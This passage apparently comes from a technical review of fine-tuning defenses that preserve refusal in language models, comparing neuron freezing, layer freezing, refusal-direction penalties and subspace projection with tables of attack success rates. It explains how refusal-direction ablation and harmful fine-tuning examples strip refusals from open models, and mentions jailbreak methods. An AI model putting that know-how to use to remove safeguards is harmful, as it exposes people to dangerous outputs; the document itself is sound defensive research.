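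Li and Kim then fine-tuned three models on harmless data under two kinds of freeze. The light freeze covered the safety-critical units and the highest-scoring complex units, about 7% of the model. The heavy freeze covered the safety-critical units and all the complex units, which make up 72% of the units in Llama 2 and 85% to 87% in the other two models. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench in percent, measured by refusal phrases.

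| Model | Training data | Before training | No freeze | Light freeze | Heavy freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.2 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| | School mathematics | 0.2 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| | Dolly | 0.2 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 1.5 | 14.2 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| | Dolly | 1.5 | 61.2 | 51.4 | 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Alpaca | 15.2 | 89.6 | 74.0 | 72.2 |
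| | School mathematics | 15.2 | 97.3 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

Unlike Wei and colleagues, Li and Kim trained the frozen models for twice as many epochs as the unfrozen ones, so that their final training loss was as low or lower. The frozen models also did about as well on ten standard tests. The gain in safety therefore can't simply come from having learned less of the new data.

After training Llama 2 on Alpaca, Li and Kim tested it on HEx-PHI, the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used, and used Llama Guard to judge the responses. The harmful-response rate was 18.4% with nothing frozen, 12.1% with about 7% of the model frozen, 8.2% with 28% frozen and 7.9% with 72% frozen. Freezing the first 7% therefore gave more than half the reduction that freezing 72% did, which is good evidence that the top-ranked units matter more for this kind of training than the average unit does.

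The table also contains strong evidence against the no-bypass claim, though Li and Kim don't present it that way. In Llama 3, the heavy freeze covered every unit that their analysis connects with safety, and they also froze the first twelve layers because of limited computing power. Harmless training on Dolly still raised the ASR from 1.5% to 40.6%. The changes must have been mostly in the remaining units, which they had classed as redundant or as utility-critical, meaning useful only for ordinary tasks. Deleting the redundant units had not harmed safety, and deleting the utility-critical units had raised the ASR with a system prompt only from 2% to 16%.

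In another experiment, they took the original Llama-7B, a pretrained model without safety training, and trained only the 20% of its units they had identified as redundant. After twice the usual number of epochs on Alpaca, it scored 3.5 on the first turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test, compared with 2.83 for a model with all its units trained and 1.32 before training. If training a fifth of the network is enough to teach it to follow instructions, it is probably enough to teach it to follow harmful ones.

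### Did the choice of neurons matter?

Li and Kim argue that freezing alone can't explain their results, because LoRA leaves all of the original weights unchanged yet weakens refusal more than full fine-tuning does. On HEx-PHI, a GPT-4 judge gave the worst score to 25.2% of answers after LoRA training on Alpaca, 16.1% after full fine-tuning and 4.5% under the heavy freeze. Li and Kim do not report freezing random neurons.

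This comparison doesn't replace a random control. LoRA can change the behavior of every layer it touches, so it doesn't freeze layers in the relevant sense. Li and Kim also took the LoRA figure from Qi and colleagues, who did the training with their own settings.

Li and Kim's comparison with another neuron-freezing method, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), is a better control. That method picks the neurons whose deactivation most changes a layer's output on safety data, removes those that also matter for Wikipedia text, and freezes the rest. In Llama 2, this freezes 0.4% of the neurons. Li and Kim also tested a version that freezes 6.3%, close to the size of their own light freeze. The table gives results after training on Alpaca, in percent.

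| Test and judge | No freeze | Zhao and colleagues, 0.4% | Zhao and colleagues, 6.3% | Li and Kim, about 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal phrases | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| AdvBench, Llama Guard | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| HEx-PHI, Llama Guard | 18.4 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 12.1 |

The choice of neurons made a difference on AdvBench, though the gap between 4.4% and 3.0% is only about eight of 520 prompts. On the harder HEx-PHI requests, the two selections of similar size did almost equally well. Freezing 0.4% of the neurons achieved most of the improvement on HEx-PHI but didn't help on AdvBench. These results are too uneven to establish that one particular set of neurons carries refusal.

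Li and Kim also sorted the units into the four groups again after ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 on Dolly. Of the 1.3% of units that had been safety-critical, about a third kept that role and the rest became complex. They take this as evidence that the model gains new abilities by converting units that used to serve safety. The results support a weaker conclusion, because complex units still contribute to safety by Li and Kim's definition. The net shift toward pure utility was also only 0.2% of the model, since 1.32% of all units went from complex to utility-critical and 1.12% went the other way.

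### Why the two results conflict

The two studies disagree about freezing in the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, but their experiments differ in almost every other respect.

| | Wei and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Unit frozen | Single weights | Whole neurons and channels |
| Ranking | Weight times gradient on refusals, within each matrix row | Activation variance on refusals minus that on ordinary text, across the model |
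| Share frozen | 10% to 67% | About 7%, 28% or 72% |
| Training data | 10 to 100 examples | All of Alpaca (52,000 examples), Dolly or school mathematics |
| Training length | Not reported for the frozen runs | Twice as many epochs for frozen models |
| Judge | Refusal phrases | Refusal phrases, Llama Guard and GPT-4 |
| ASR on AdvBench without freezing | 94% after 100 examples | 5.3% after Alpaca |

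Li and Kim attribute the conflicting results to their method. They say that the neuron is the right unit, that their four groups separate safety from utility more finely, and that ranking across the whole model finds components that a search within each layer misses. They stress that the earlier method failed after training on as few as 50 Alpaca examples, while theirs still worked after training on the whole dataset.

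The last row of the table is a problem for this account. Wei and colleagues' unfrozen model complied with 94% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples, while Li and Kim's complied with 5.3% after training on a dataset 520 times as large. The scoring method can't explain the gap, because both studies searched for refusal phrases in answers to AdvBench prompts. Li and Kim's baseline is more typical for Alpaca. Their GPT-4 judge gave the worst score to 16.1% of the answers, the same figure Qi and colleagues had reported for that model and dataset.

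The ASR that Wei and colleagues report looks much more like the result of training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues trained this model on ten and fifty harmful examples and got harmfulness rates of 50.0% and 80.3%. Wei and colleagues followed the same setup and got 53% and 91%. Either the training was much more aggressive than ordinary Alpaca training or the examples were not ordinary Alpaca examples, but Wei and colleagues don't give enough detail about these runs to tell which.

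In both cases, the attack was far stronger than anything Li and Kim tried on Llama 2, and attack strength probably explains most of the conflict. Their own table supports this. The light freeze prevented 46% to 71% of the rise in ASR on Llama 2, where unfrozen training raised it by 5 to 12 points, but only 16% to 30% on Llama 3 and Mistral, where it rose by 13 to 82 points. Wei and colleagues' results show the same pattern within one model, where freezing two-thirds of the weights prevented more than half of the damage from ten examples but almost none of the damage from a hundred. Li and Kim instead explain the Mistral result by arguing that a model with weak safety to begin with can't be expected to keep it. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the Llama 3 result well, because Llama 3 refused over 98% of the AdvBench prompts before training.

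The size of the frozen unit seems to matter less. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* reports an experiment that froze single weights, as Wei and colleagues did, but trained on harmless mathematics, as Li and Kim did. Freezing the weights most important for safety cut the average ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20.8% to 9.2%, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 40.4%. So freezing single weights can work about as well as freezing neurons when the training is harmless. An experiment that compared freezing weights with freezing neurons under the same attack would settle the question, and it would take little compute.

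### Freezing a block of layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a coarser version of the same idea, called Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT). It assumes that a model distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary ones in a few consecutive layers. Li and Kim describe how SPPFT finds these layers and test it against their own method.

The search starts by comparing each layer's outputs for ordinary and malicious questions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. This rules out layers that treat the two kinds of question alike. To find where the block starts and ends, the method then scales up the signal in one candidate range of layers after another and counts how many harmless questions the model refuses. It picks the range that causes the most refusals, because amplifying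 layers that produce refusals should make the model refuse too much. During fine-tuning, the method freezes every weight in that range.

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the recommended block is layers 6 to 14, nine of the 32 layers, or 28.1% of the parameters. Li and Kim enlarged the part they froze to 28.1% so that both methods would constrain the same share of the model. The table gives their results in percent.

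| Training data | Test and judge | No freeze | SPPFT | Li and Kim's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | AdvBench, refusal phrases | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| | HEx-PHI, Llama Guard | 18.4 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| School mathematics | AdvBench, refusal phrases | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| | HEx-PHI, Llama Guard | 17.9 | 11.8 | 10.3 |

SPPFT helped in all four rows, but less than freezing an equal number of scattered units. On HEx-PHI after Alpaca training, freezing nine whole layers gave the same 12.1% rate as freezing about 7% of the units across the model. If the middle layers held the refusal mechanism, freezing all of them should have done much better. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the rival method and covers only harmless training data.

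Fine-tuning can also work around a frozen block of layers. The block's inputs can change because layers 1 to 5 still train, and the 18 layers after the block can learn to ignore its output. The middle layers might then still compute harmfulness correctly, but the result would have no effect on the answer. Freezing units scattered across all layers leaves fewer stretches of fully trainable layers, which may be why it worked better at the same size.

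Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) are more critical of SPPFT in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, reporting that it performs poorly under realistic conditions. They also report that freezing safety-sensitive weights, as Wei and colleagues did, brings no meaningful improvement. Their training data mixed general dialogue with conversations that require logical and mathematical reasoning. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with and without deliberately harmful examples in the data.

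Du and colleagues attribute the good results of earlier defenses to easy data. Many defense papers fine-tune on classification tasks, such as labeling the sentiment of a film review, and learning to print one label need not change much about how a model holds a conversation. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement about SPPFT, since Li and Kim trained on Alpaca and school mathematics, neither of which is a classification task. They also propose their own defense, which penalizes drift along the refusal direction, so Du and colleagues have some incentive to find that older methods fail.

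Du and colleagues also describe a softer alternative to freezing, a defense called SWAT. It looks for modules that can be trained without much loss of safety, gives them more of the learning during a warm-up phase, and lets the other modules change later. Du and colleagues say its effectiveness depends on the model.

### Freezing in rotated coordinates

All of these methods freeze selected existing parts of the model. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* argues that no such selection can work well, because what a model learned in safety training is spread over combinations of weights, and when one weight in a combination is frozen, fine-tuning can still change the combination through the others.

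A toy example shows the problem. Suppose a layer has two incoming activations, and harmful prompts always produce the pattern $h = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. One output of the layer then equals

$$w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Refusal depends on the sum of the two weights. Freezing $w_1$ doesn't protect it, because training can change the sum through $w_2$. Freezing both protects it, but then the layer can't learn anything. Now describe the same two weights by their sum and their difference:

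$$\tilde{w}_1 = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \tilde{w}_2 = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Reparameterizing the weights does not change what the layer computes. Freezing $\tilde{w}_1$ keeps the response to harmful prompts fixed, while $\tilde{w}_2$ can still learn.

The defense, WSR-Tune, does this for large matrices in four steps:

1. Run harmful prompts with refusals through the model, and collect the activations $H$ that enter each chosen matrix $W$.
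2. Find the main patterns in these activations by a singular value decomposition, $HH^{\top} = U\Sigma U^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are patterns at right angles to each other, ordered by how strongly they occur.
3. Rewrite the matrix as $\tilde{W} = WU$, so that each column of $\tilde{W}$ holds the layer's response to one pattern.
4. Add up the size of the gradient of the refusal loss for each entry of $\tilde{W}$, freeze the top 10% in each layer, and train the others.

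Unlike SNIP, the score in the last step leaves out the weight's value. A near-zero weight with a large gradient therefore ranks high and gets frozen, which avoids the drawback of SNIP described above.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a Llama-2-7B model, which they describe as safety-tuned, on a harmless task. They averaged the ASR over plain harmful requests and three jailbreak methods, which rewrite a request to get past a model's refusals. The average was 53.8% without freezing. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the original weights reduced it to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%, and freezing 10% of the rotated weights reduced it to 14.7%.

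This curve bends like Li and Kim's. The first 10% of the original weights removed about 20 points and the last 20% removed only 3, so the ranking finds weights that matter more than average. The curve is further evidence for the route claim under harmless training, though the main results don't include a run with random weights frozen.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, rotation added less. The mask in the original coordinates cut the average ASR from 20.8% to 9.2%, and rotation cut it further, to 6.9%, while mathematics accuracy fell from 40.4% to 39.0%. Ordinary freezing accounted for about five-sixths of the total reduction in ASR. The researchers add the gain in safety to the change in accuracy, which puts the rotated version ahead by a small margin, 0.85 points. The sum gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of mathematics accuracy.

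They also tested several models newer than Llama 2, though all date from 2024. The table compares ordinary training, WSR-Tune, and SN-Tune, the defense by Zhao and colleagues that freezes safety neurons. Each cell gives the average ASR, then the accuracy on the new mathematics task, both in percent.

| Model | Ordinary training | SN-Tune | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7 / 21.5 | 21.8 / 19.4 | 6.4 / 22.4 |
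| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3 / 12.1 | 54.4 / 13.6 | 5.6 / 13.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6 / 67.3 | 37.6 / 69.5 | 2.7 / 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4 / 69.8 | 36.9 / 74.4 | 5.0 / 70.8 |

WSR-Tune had a lower ASR than ordinary training in all four models and learned the task slightly better. The safety gains were small, 0.4 to 3.7 points, because ordinary training did little damage to safety here.

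Freezing is unlikely to explain the results for SN-Tune. Li and Kim found that freezing these neurons in Llama 2 slightly improved safety on most measures, while here the frozen models were up to 45 points less safe than models with nothing frozen. Holding a small share of neurons constant shouldn't make a model comply with more harmful requests. Some other difference in training is a more likely cause. In this comparison, the researchers say they chose a separate learning rate for each method to balance task performance against safety, and a higher learning rate for SN-Tune would produce this kind of result. Until someone repeats the comparison with identical settings, it is weak evidence about whether safety neurons exist or where they are.

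On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model trained with SN-Tune still refused every plain AdvBench request. Its average ASR of 27.2% came entirely from the three jailbreak methods, two of which succeeded about 45% of the time. This experiment therefore measures how well a model resists jailbreaks after mathematics training, not whether it still refuses plain harmful requests. Wei and colleagues' model had lost the ability to refuse plain requests after 100 examples. The comparisons of WSR-Tune with other defenses also used harmless training data, so they offer some support for the route claim but don't test how well the rotated freeze would withstand a deliberate attempt to remove refusal.

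## Penalizing drift along the refusal direction

Freezing a layer's weights doesn't stop its inputs from changing, so some defenses constrain the activations instead. They let the model train but add a penalty to the loss when its activations move along the refusal direction.

### Computing, removing and adding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads and adds to. They recorded it at the last few tokens of the prompt, which the chat format places after the user's instruction. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted one average from the other:

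$$r = \operatorname{mean}(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \operatorname{mean}(x \mid \text{harmless}).$$

This gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and token. Using another 32 prompts of each kind, they kept the candidate that was best at stopping refusals when removed and causing them when added, with little other effect on the model.

With $\hat{r}$ as the same vector scaled to length one, removal replaces every activation list $x$ with

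$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x).$$

If $x$ contains three units of $\hat{r}$, the operation subtracts those three units and leaves everything at right angles to $\hat{r}$ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token. Before this, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Without the direction, they largely stopped refusing. For the addition test, Arditi and colleagues added $r$ at the one layer it came from, and the models refused harmless instructions. Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

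Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by subtracting the part along $\hat{r}$ from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. This has the same effect as removing it from the activations and needs no training or harmful examples. They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The ASR for Qwen 7B was 79.2% with the model's default system prompt and 74.8% without it. For Llama-2 7B, it was 22.6% with the system prompt and 79.9% without, and for Llama-2 70B, it was 4.4% and 62.9%. Removing the direction therefore works well on Llama 2 without a system prompt, but with one, something besides this direction can probably still produce refusals.

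### One direction or several

Subtracting averages gives a single vector per layer and token, so it can't reveal whether other directions would work too. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that optimizes several orthogonal directions so that any combination of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 vectors from it and removing them one at a time. They found cones with several dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, so the vector that Arditi and colleagues computed is probably one of many that would pass the same tests.

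Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven groups of prompts, such as hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Adding any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusals, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Removing the direction computed from safety prompts made safety refusals collapse, but refusal rates stayed at roughly 30% to 50% for incomplete questions and other groups unrelated to safety.

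These findings create two problems for a defense that anchors one direction. Training may weaken refusal through directions the penalty doesn't cover. And since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 can control refusal about equally well, a change in the direction doesn't necessarily mean that refusal has weakened.

### Measuring drift

Du and colleagues compute a refusal direction for every layer before fine-tuning, using the last token of the prompt. They recompute it at several points during training and measure drift by the cosine between the old and new directions. A cosine of 1 means the direction hasn't changed.

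Du and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Qwen2 chat models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with rank-8 LoRA for ten epochs, using 6,659 reasoning problems with worked solutions and 10,000 Alpaca samples. The refusal direction drifted in all three models, and much of the drift happened in the first epoch. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2. They suggest that the first updates move the direction most because the loss is high at the start, which makes those updates large.

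The cosine is an imperfect measure of lost refusal, as an invented example with two activations shows. Suppose harmful prompts average (4, 0) and harmless prompts average (0, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 0). If fine-tuning moves only the harmless prompts, to (0, −3), the new difference is (4, 3), and its cosine with the old direction is 0.8. This looks like damage to refusal but may not be, because the model responds to harmful prompts exactly as before. If fine-tuning instead moves only the harmful prompts, to (1, 0), the cosine is still 1, but the signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts has lost three-quarters of its strength, which could end refusal.

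A recomputed direction may also no longer control refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) presents a defense that trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is partly removed. Its developers tried updating the direction during training, but the updated directions were very unstable and rarely passed both the removal and the addition test, so they computed the direction once beforehand. Their training was meant to change how the model refuses, so ordinary fine-tuning may disturb the direction less. Still, Du and colleagues don't report repeating the two tests on their recomputed directions, so a low cosine could mean that refusal now depends on a different direction, or that the subtraction no longer finds a refusal direction.

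### The ProCon penalty

ProCon, the defense that Du and colleagues propose, tries to prevent drift by holding activations in place along the original direction. Before training, it runs every training example through the model. For each token $j$ of the wanted answer and each layer $l$, it records how much of the refusal direction the activations contain:

$$z_0^{(l)}(j) = r^{(l)}\cdot x_j^{(l)}.$$

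During training, it computes the same quantity again at step $t$ and adds the difference to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|\,z_t^{(l)}(j) - z_0^{(l)}(j)\,\right|.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a token's activation starts with a component of 2.0 along the refusal direction and training reduces it to 1.4, the token adds $0.6\alpha$ to the loss at that layer. Activations can move any distance at right angles to the direction without penalty, which leaves the model room to learn the new task.

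Du and colleagues used the penalty in two ways. One keeps $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training. Larger values made the models safer but worse at the task, so the other applies a strong penalty ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) only in an extra phase at the start, which took about four epochs for the Llama models and about sixteen for Qwen2. Ten epochs of ordinary training then follow with no penalty.

Both versions can also include 1,000 safety samples. Ordinary instructions lie mostly on the harmless side of the refusal direction, and Du and colleagues argue that data from both sides gives the penalty a stronger signal. With these samples, the strong phase could be about half as long.

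Penalizing every layer worked better than penalizing only the last. For Llama 2, the steady penalty reduced the ASR after harmless training from 61.18% to 28.82% when applied to all layers and to 48.33% when applied only to the last. Later layers inherit changes from earlier ones, so a penalty on the last layer has to correct drift that has already built up. Keeping a very light penalty after the strong phase changed the ASR by at most about three points and sometimes raised it.

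### Results with and without harmful training data

Du and colleagues tested the defense most thoroughly on Llama 2, after adding 100 harmful requests with compliant answers to the training data. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses without a refusal phrase, averaged over six sets of test requests, two with plain harmful requests and four with jailbreaks. The table also gives GPT-4's harmfulness ratings from 1 to 5, averaged separately for the plain and jailbreak sets.

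| Version of Llama 2 | ASR (%) | Rating, plain requests | Rating, jailbreaks | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.12 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary training | 67.06 | 2.96 | 4.16 | 66.6 |
| Steady penalty | 55.97 | 2.97 | 3.97 | 65.6 |
| Strong early penalty | 39.82 | 2.21 | 2.33 | 66.8 |
| Safety data alone | 46.43 | 1.44 | 3.92 | 65.0 |
| Steady penalty with safety data | 21.55 | 1.35 | 2.02 | 66.4 |
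| Strong early penalty with safety data | 15.21 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 66.6 |

The paper's text reports an 11.09-point improvement for both the strong early penalty and the steady one, but the figures in its table give 27.24 points for the strong early penalty. For comparison, freezing layers with SPPFT left the ASR at 76.21%, and projecting the finished update with SafeLoRA left it at 38.70%.

All the trained versions in the table learned the task about equally well, so learning less doesn't explain why some were safer. The strong early penalty prevented 45% of the rise in ASR, safety data alone prevented 34%, and the two together prevented 85%. The steady penalty prevented only 18%.

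Safety data alone restored most of the model's refusals of plain harmful requests but did little against jailbreaks. The steady penalty alone made no difference to plain requests. Adding either penalty to the safety data improved the rating by only about 0.1 points for plain requests, but by about 2 points for jailbreaks. Combining a penalty with safety data may therefore protect against jailbreaks in a way that neither does alone, but the evidence that the penalty preserves refusal of plain requests is much weaker.

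The table gives the ASR in percent for all three models after training on the reasoning problems and Alpaca without any harmful examples.

| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.12 | 5.73 | 18.91 |
| Ordinary training | 61.18 | 71.30 | 69.09 |
| Steady penalty | 28.82 | 62.70 | 36.27 |
| Strong early penalty | 20.49 | 37.88 | 33.52 |
| Safety data alone | 35.27 | not reported | not reported |
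| Steady penalty with safety data | 17.00 | 12.49 | 21.15 |
| Strong early penalty with safety data | 12.88 | 9.15 | 17.58 |

The strong early penalty alone prevented between half and three-quarters of the rise in ASR without lowering task accuracy. The lack of results for safety data alone matters most for Llama 3, where adding the data to the steady penalty cut the ASR from 62.70% to 12.49%. Du and colleagues also added the same data to SWAT, a rival defense that shifts learning onto more robust modules. SWAT's ASR fell from 31.37% to 11.03% on Llama 3 and from 55.87% to 20.91% on Qwen2. With safety data, the two different defenses ended within a few points of each other, which suggests that the data accounted for much of the reduction in ASR.

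### Does drift cause the loss of refusal?

Du and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the main causes of lost safety. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation because they intervened on the drift by penalizing it. In all three models, the penalty brought the cosine closer to 1 and the ASR fell. The version with the least drift was also the safest.

But the penalty could lower both drift and harm without one causing the other. Large early updates may shift many things in the model, including the refusal direction and whatever else refusal depends on. Any penalty that restrains these updates would then both reduce drift and preserve refusal. Penalizing movement along a random direction in each layer would help separate the two explanations, but Du and colleagues don't report such a run.

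Another reason for doubt is that the penalty acts on the tokens of training answers, while the refusal direction comes from the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. In the benign runs without safety data, the penalty includes no deliberately harmful prompts, so it can affect how the model handles them only through weights they share with ordinary text. Under attack, harmful requests are only 100 of the 16,759 training examples. The safety samples add harmful prompts to the penalty, but they also teach the model to refuse, so the results can't separate the two effects. A run that used the safety samples only in the penalty would separate them.

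Llama 3 is also a difficult case for the causal claim. The steady penalty reduced its drift, but the ASR after benign training was 62.70%, compared with 71.30% with no defense. Du and colleagues measured drift only in the benign runs, so their results don't show how far the direction moved in the models they trained on harmful examples.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, provide more detailed evidence that drift and harm go together. They freeze the whole model and train small edits to its activations at chosen layers. Their penalty applies to the part of each edit that lies inside a refusal cone computed from the original model. To measure drift, they recompute the cone after training and compare the subspaces that the two cones span. The result is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. They varied the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

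| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Cone drift | ASR (%) | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41 | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27 | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17 | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12 | 0.772 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 9 | 0.764 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.749 |

The ASR fell steadily as drift decreased, and at the strongest setting it was no higher than before training. Asif and Amiri also followed an unpenalized model through 1,000 training steps. After 200 steps, its drift was 0.13 and its ASR 17%, almost the same as in a fully trained model with $\lambda$ at 0.05. Similar drift therefore went with about the same ASR whether a short run or a penalty had kept it low. In the unpenalized run, harmful prompts also came to activate the original subspace 32% less strongly, so the cone's position wasn't the only thing that changed.

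This is good evidence of a close link, but Asif and Amiri don't compare their cone with a random subspace of equal size, a gap the ProCon experiments share. Their main test also used only ten harmful training examples. The penalized Llama model had an ASR of 0.85% on AdvBench, against 70.5% after ordinary LoRA training. They don't report whether the penalized model learned the ten examples, and a model that failed to learn them would also keep refusing. The penalized model's mathematics accuracy was 67.0%, against 76.0% for the LoRA model, though neither had trained on mathematics in this test.

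The runs on harmless data are better evidence that the penalized model can still learn. After training on school mathematics, it scored 79.3% on the task, close to the LoRA model's 81.0%, and its ASR on AdvBench was 3.5%, compared with 36.0% for the LoRA model. However, the penalty is not the only difference between the two models, because LoRA changes what the layers compute, while the penalized model is a frozen model with edited activations.

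Together, the experiments support a limited version of the route claim, in which ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal partly through changes along these directions or through changes that accompany them closely. The high remaining ASRs are weaker evidence of bypass routes than they seem, because ProCon's steady penalty is light enough for the projections to move and its strong penalty ends before the last ten epochs. A model that complied after fine-tuning could therefore have lost the located component during training. To find a bypass route, researchers would need to show that the model complies while harmful prompts still activate the original direction as strongly as before.

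### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues argue that a defense has to constrain both weights and activations, and they call their combined method Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC). Their argument builds on the simplified layer $y = f(Wh)$. If fine-tuning changes the original weights $W_0$ by $\Delta W$ and the original input $h_0$ by $\Delta h$, the change in output, leaving out the fixed function $f$, is

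$$\Delta y = W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0 + \Delta W\,\Delta h.$$

The first term is the change that remains when the layer is frozen. If a defense instead keeps the activations fixed on a set of reference prompts, $\Delta W$ can still be large and change the output for harmful prompts outside that set.

This explains how each constraint could fail but doesn't show that it will. The formula limits how much a layer's output can change, but it doesn't determine whether the model will comply with a request. The two sources of change also aren't independent across a whole network. The activations entering a layer can change only if an earlier weight has changed, so constraining every weight in the network would also keep the activations from changing. The argument applies to partial constraints, which are the only useful kind because the model has to learn something.

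CWAC constrains the weights by projection. It records the inputs to one matrix in each chosen layer while the original model refuses harmful prompts, and finds the directions in which these inputs have almost no component. During training, it keeps only the part of each update that acts on those directions, so $\Delta W h_0 \approx 0$ for an original harmful input $h_0$. This approximation depends on harmful prompts continuing to produce their original inputs. Once other parts of the network change and the input becomes $h_0 + \Delta h$, the terms $W_0\Delta h$ and $\Delta W\Delta h$ can both alter the output. The activation constraint helps by keeping $\Delta h$ small.

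CWAC constrains activations using a sparse autoencoder. Peng and colleagues trained it on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the original model refused, and selected 100 features linked to refusal. Each fine-tuning batch also includes some harmful prompts, with a penalty if these features differ from their original values. These prompts are used only to compute the penalty, not to train the model to refuse. The activation half of CWAC alone is therefore close to the run missing from the ProCon experiments, although it protects 100 features instead of one direction.

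Peng and colleagues tested each half separately after harmless training on film reviews, news topics and school mathematics. The table gives the harmful-response rate in percent, averaged over the three tasks. These averages are recalculated from the results for each task because two of the averages printed in the paper don't match those results.

| Model | Ordinary training | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
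|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

The activation penalty alone removed between half and two-thirds of the harmful responses. So penalizing activations on harmful prompts can preserve much of a model's refusal without adding examples of refusals, at least when the training data is harmless. The weight constraint alone did better in every model.

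The evidence that both the weight constraint and the activation penalty are needed is weaker. Adding the penalty to the constraint lowered the rate by 2 to 7 points in three models and raised it by nearly 5 in Mistral. Differences this small may be variation between runs. For ordinary training on the same three tasks, the paper's main results give Llama-3-8B an average of 66.0% instead of 52.2%, and Peng and colleagues don't explain the gap.

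The combined method also partly preserved refusal when the data contained harmful examples. With 5% harmful examples mixed into the film reviews, Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 10.5% of test prompts, compared with 72.7% after ordinary training. With 50%, the rates were 30.8% and 82.0%. Raising the learning rate weakened refusal more. In a separate experiment, the harmful response rate with both constraints rose from 35% to 68% as the learning rate increased to $10^{-4}$, five times the default, while ordinary training reached 80%. Task accuracy stayed high at these settings, but the model lost most of its refusals even with both constraints.

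## Keeping updates inside or outside a fixed safety subspace

CWAC chooses the directions for its weight constraint by running harmful prompts through the model. Other defenses need no prompts, because they compare a chat model with the pretrained model that its developer started from. For each weight matrix, they compute

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish both versions, so anyone can compute $V$ by subtraction. The model learns to refuse during post-training, so $V$ must contain the changes that produce refusal. It also contains everything else the model learned at that stage, including how to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The defenses based on $V$ assume that its directions form a safety subspace and that updates inside it are safe.

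### Projecting the finished update

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, apply $V$ after ordinary LoRA training has ended. Their method works on one layer at a time:

1. Compute $C = VV^{\top}/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$.
2. Multiply the layer's trained update $\Delta W$ by $C$, and compute the cosine between $C\Delta W$ and $\Delta W$.
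3. If the cosine is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. Otherwise, leave the update alone.

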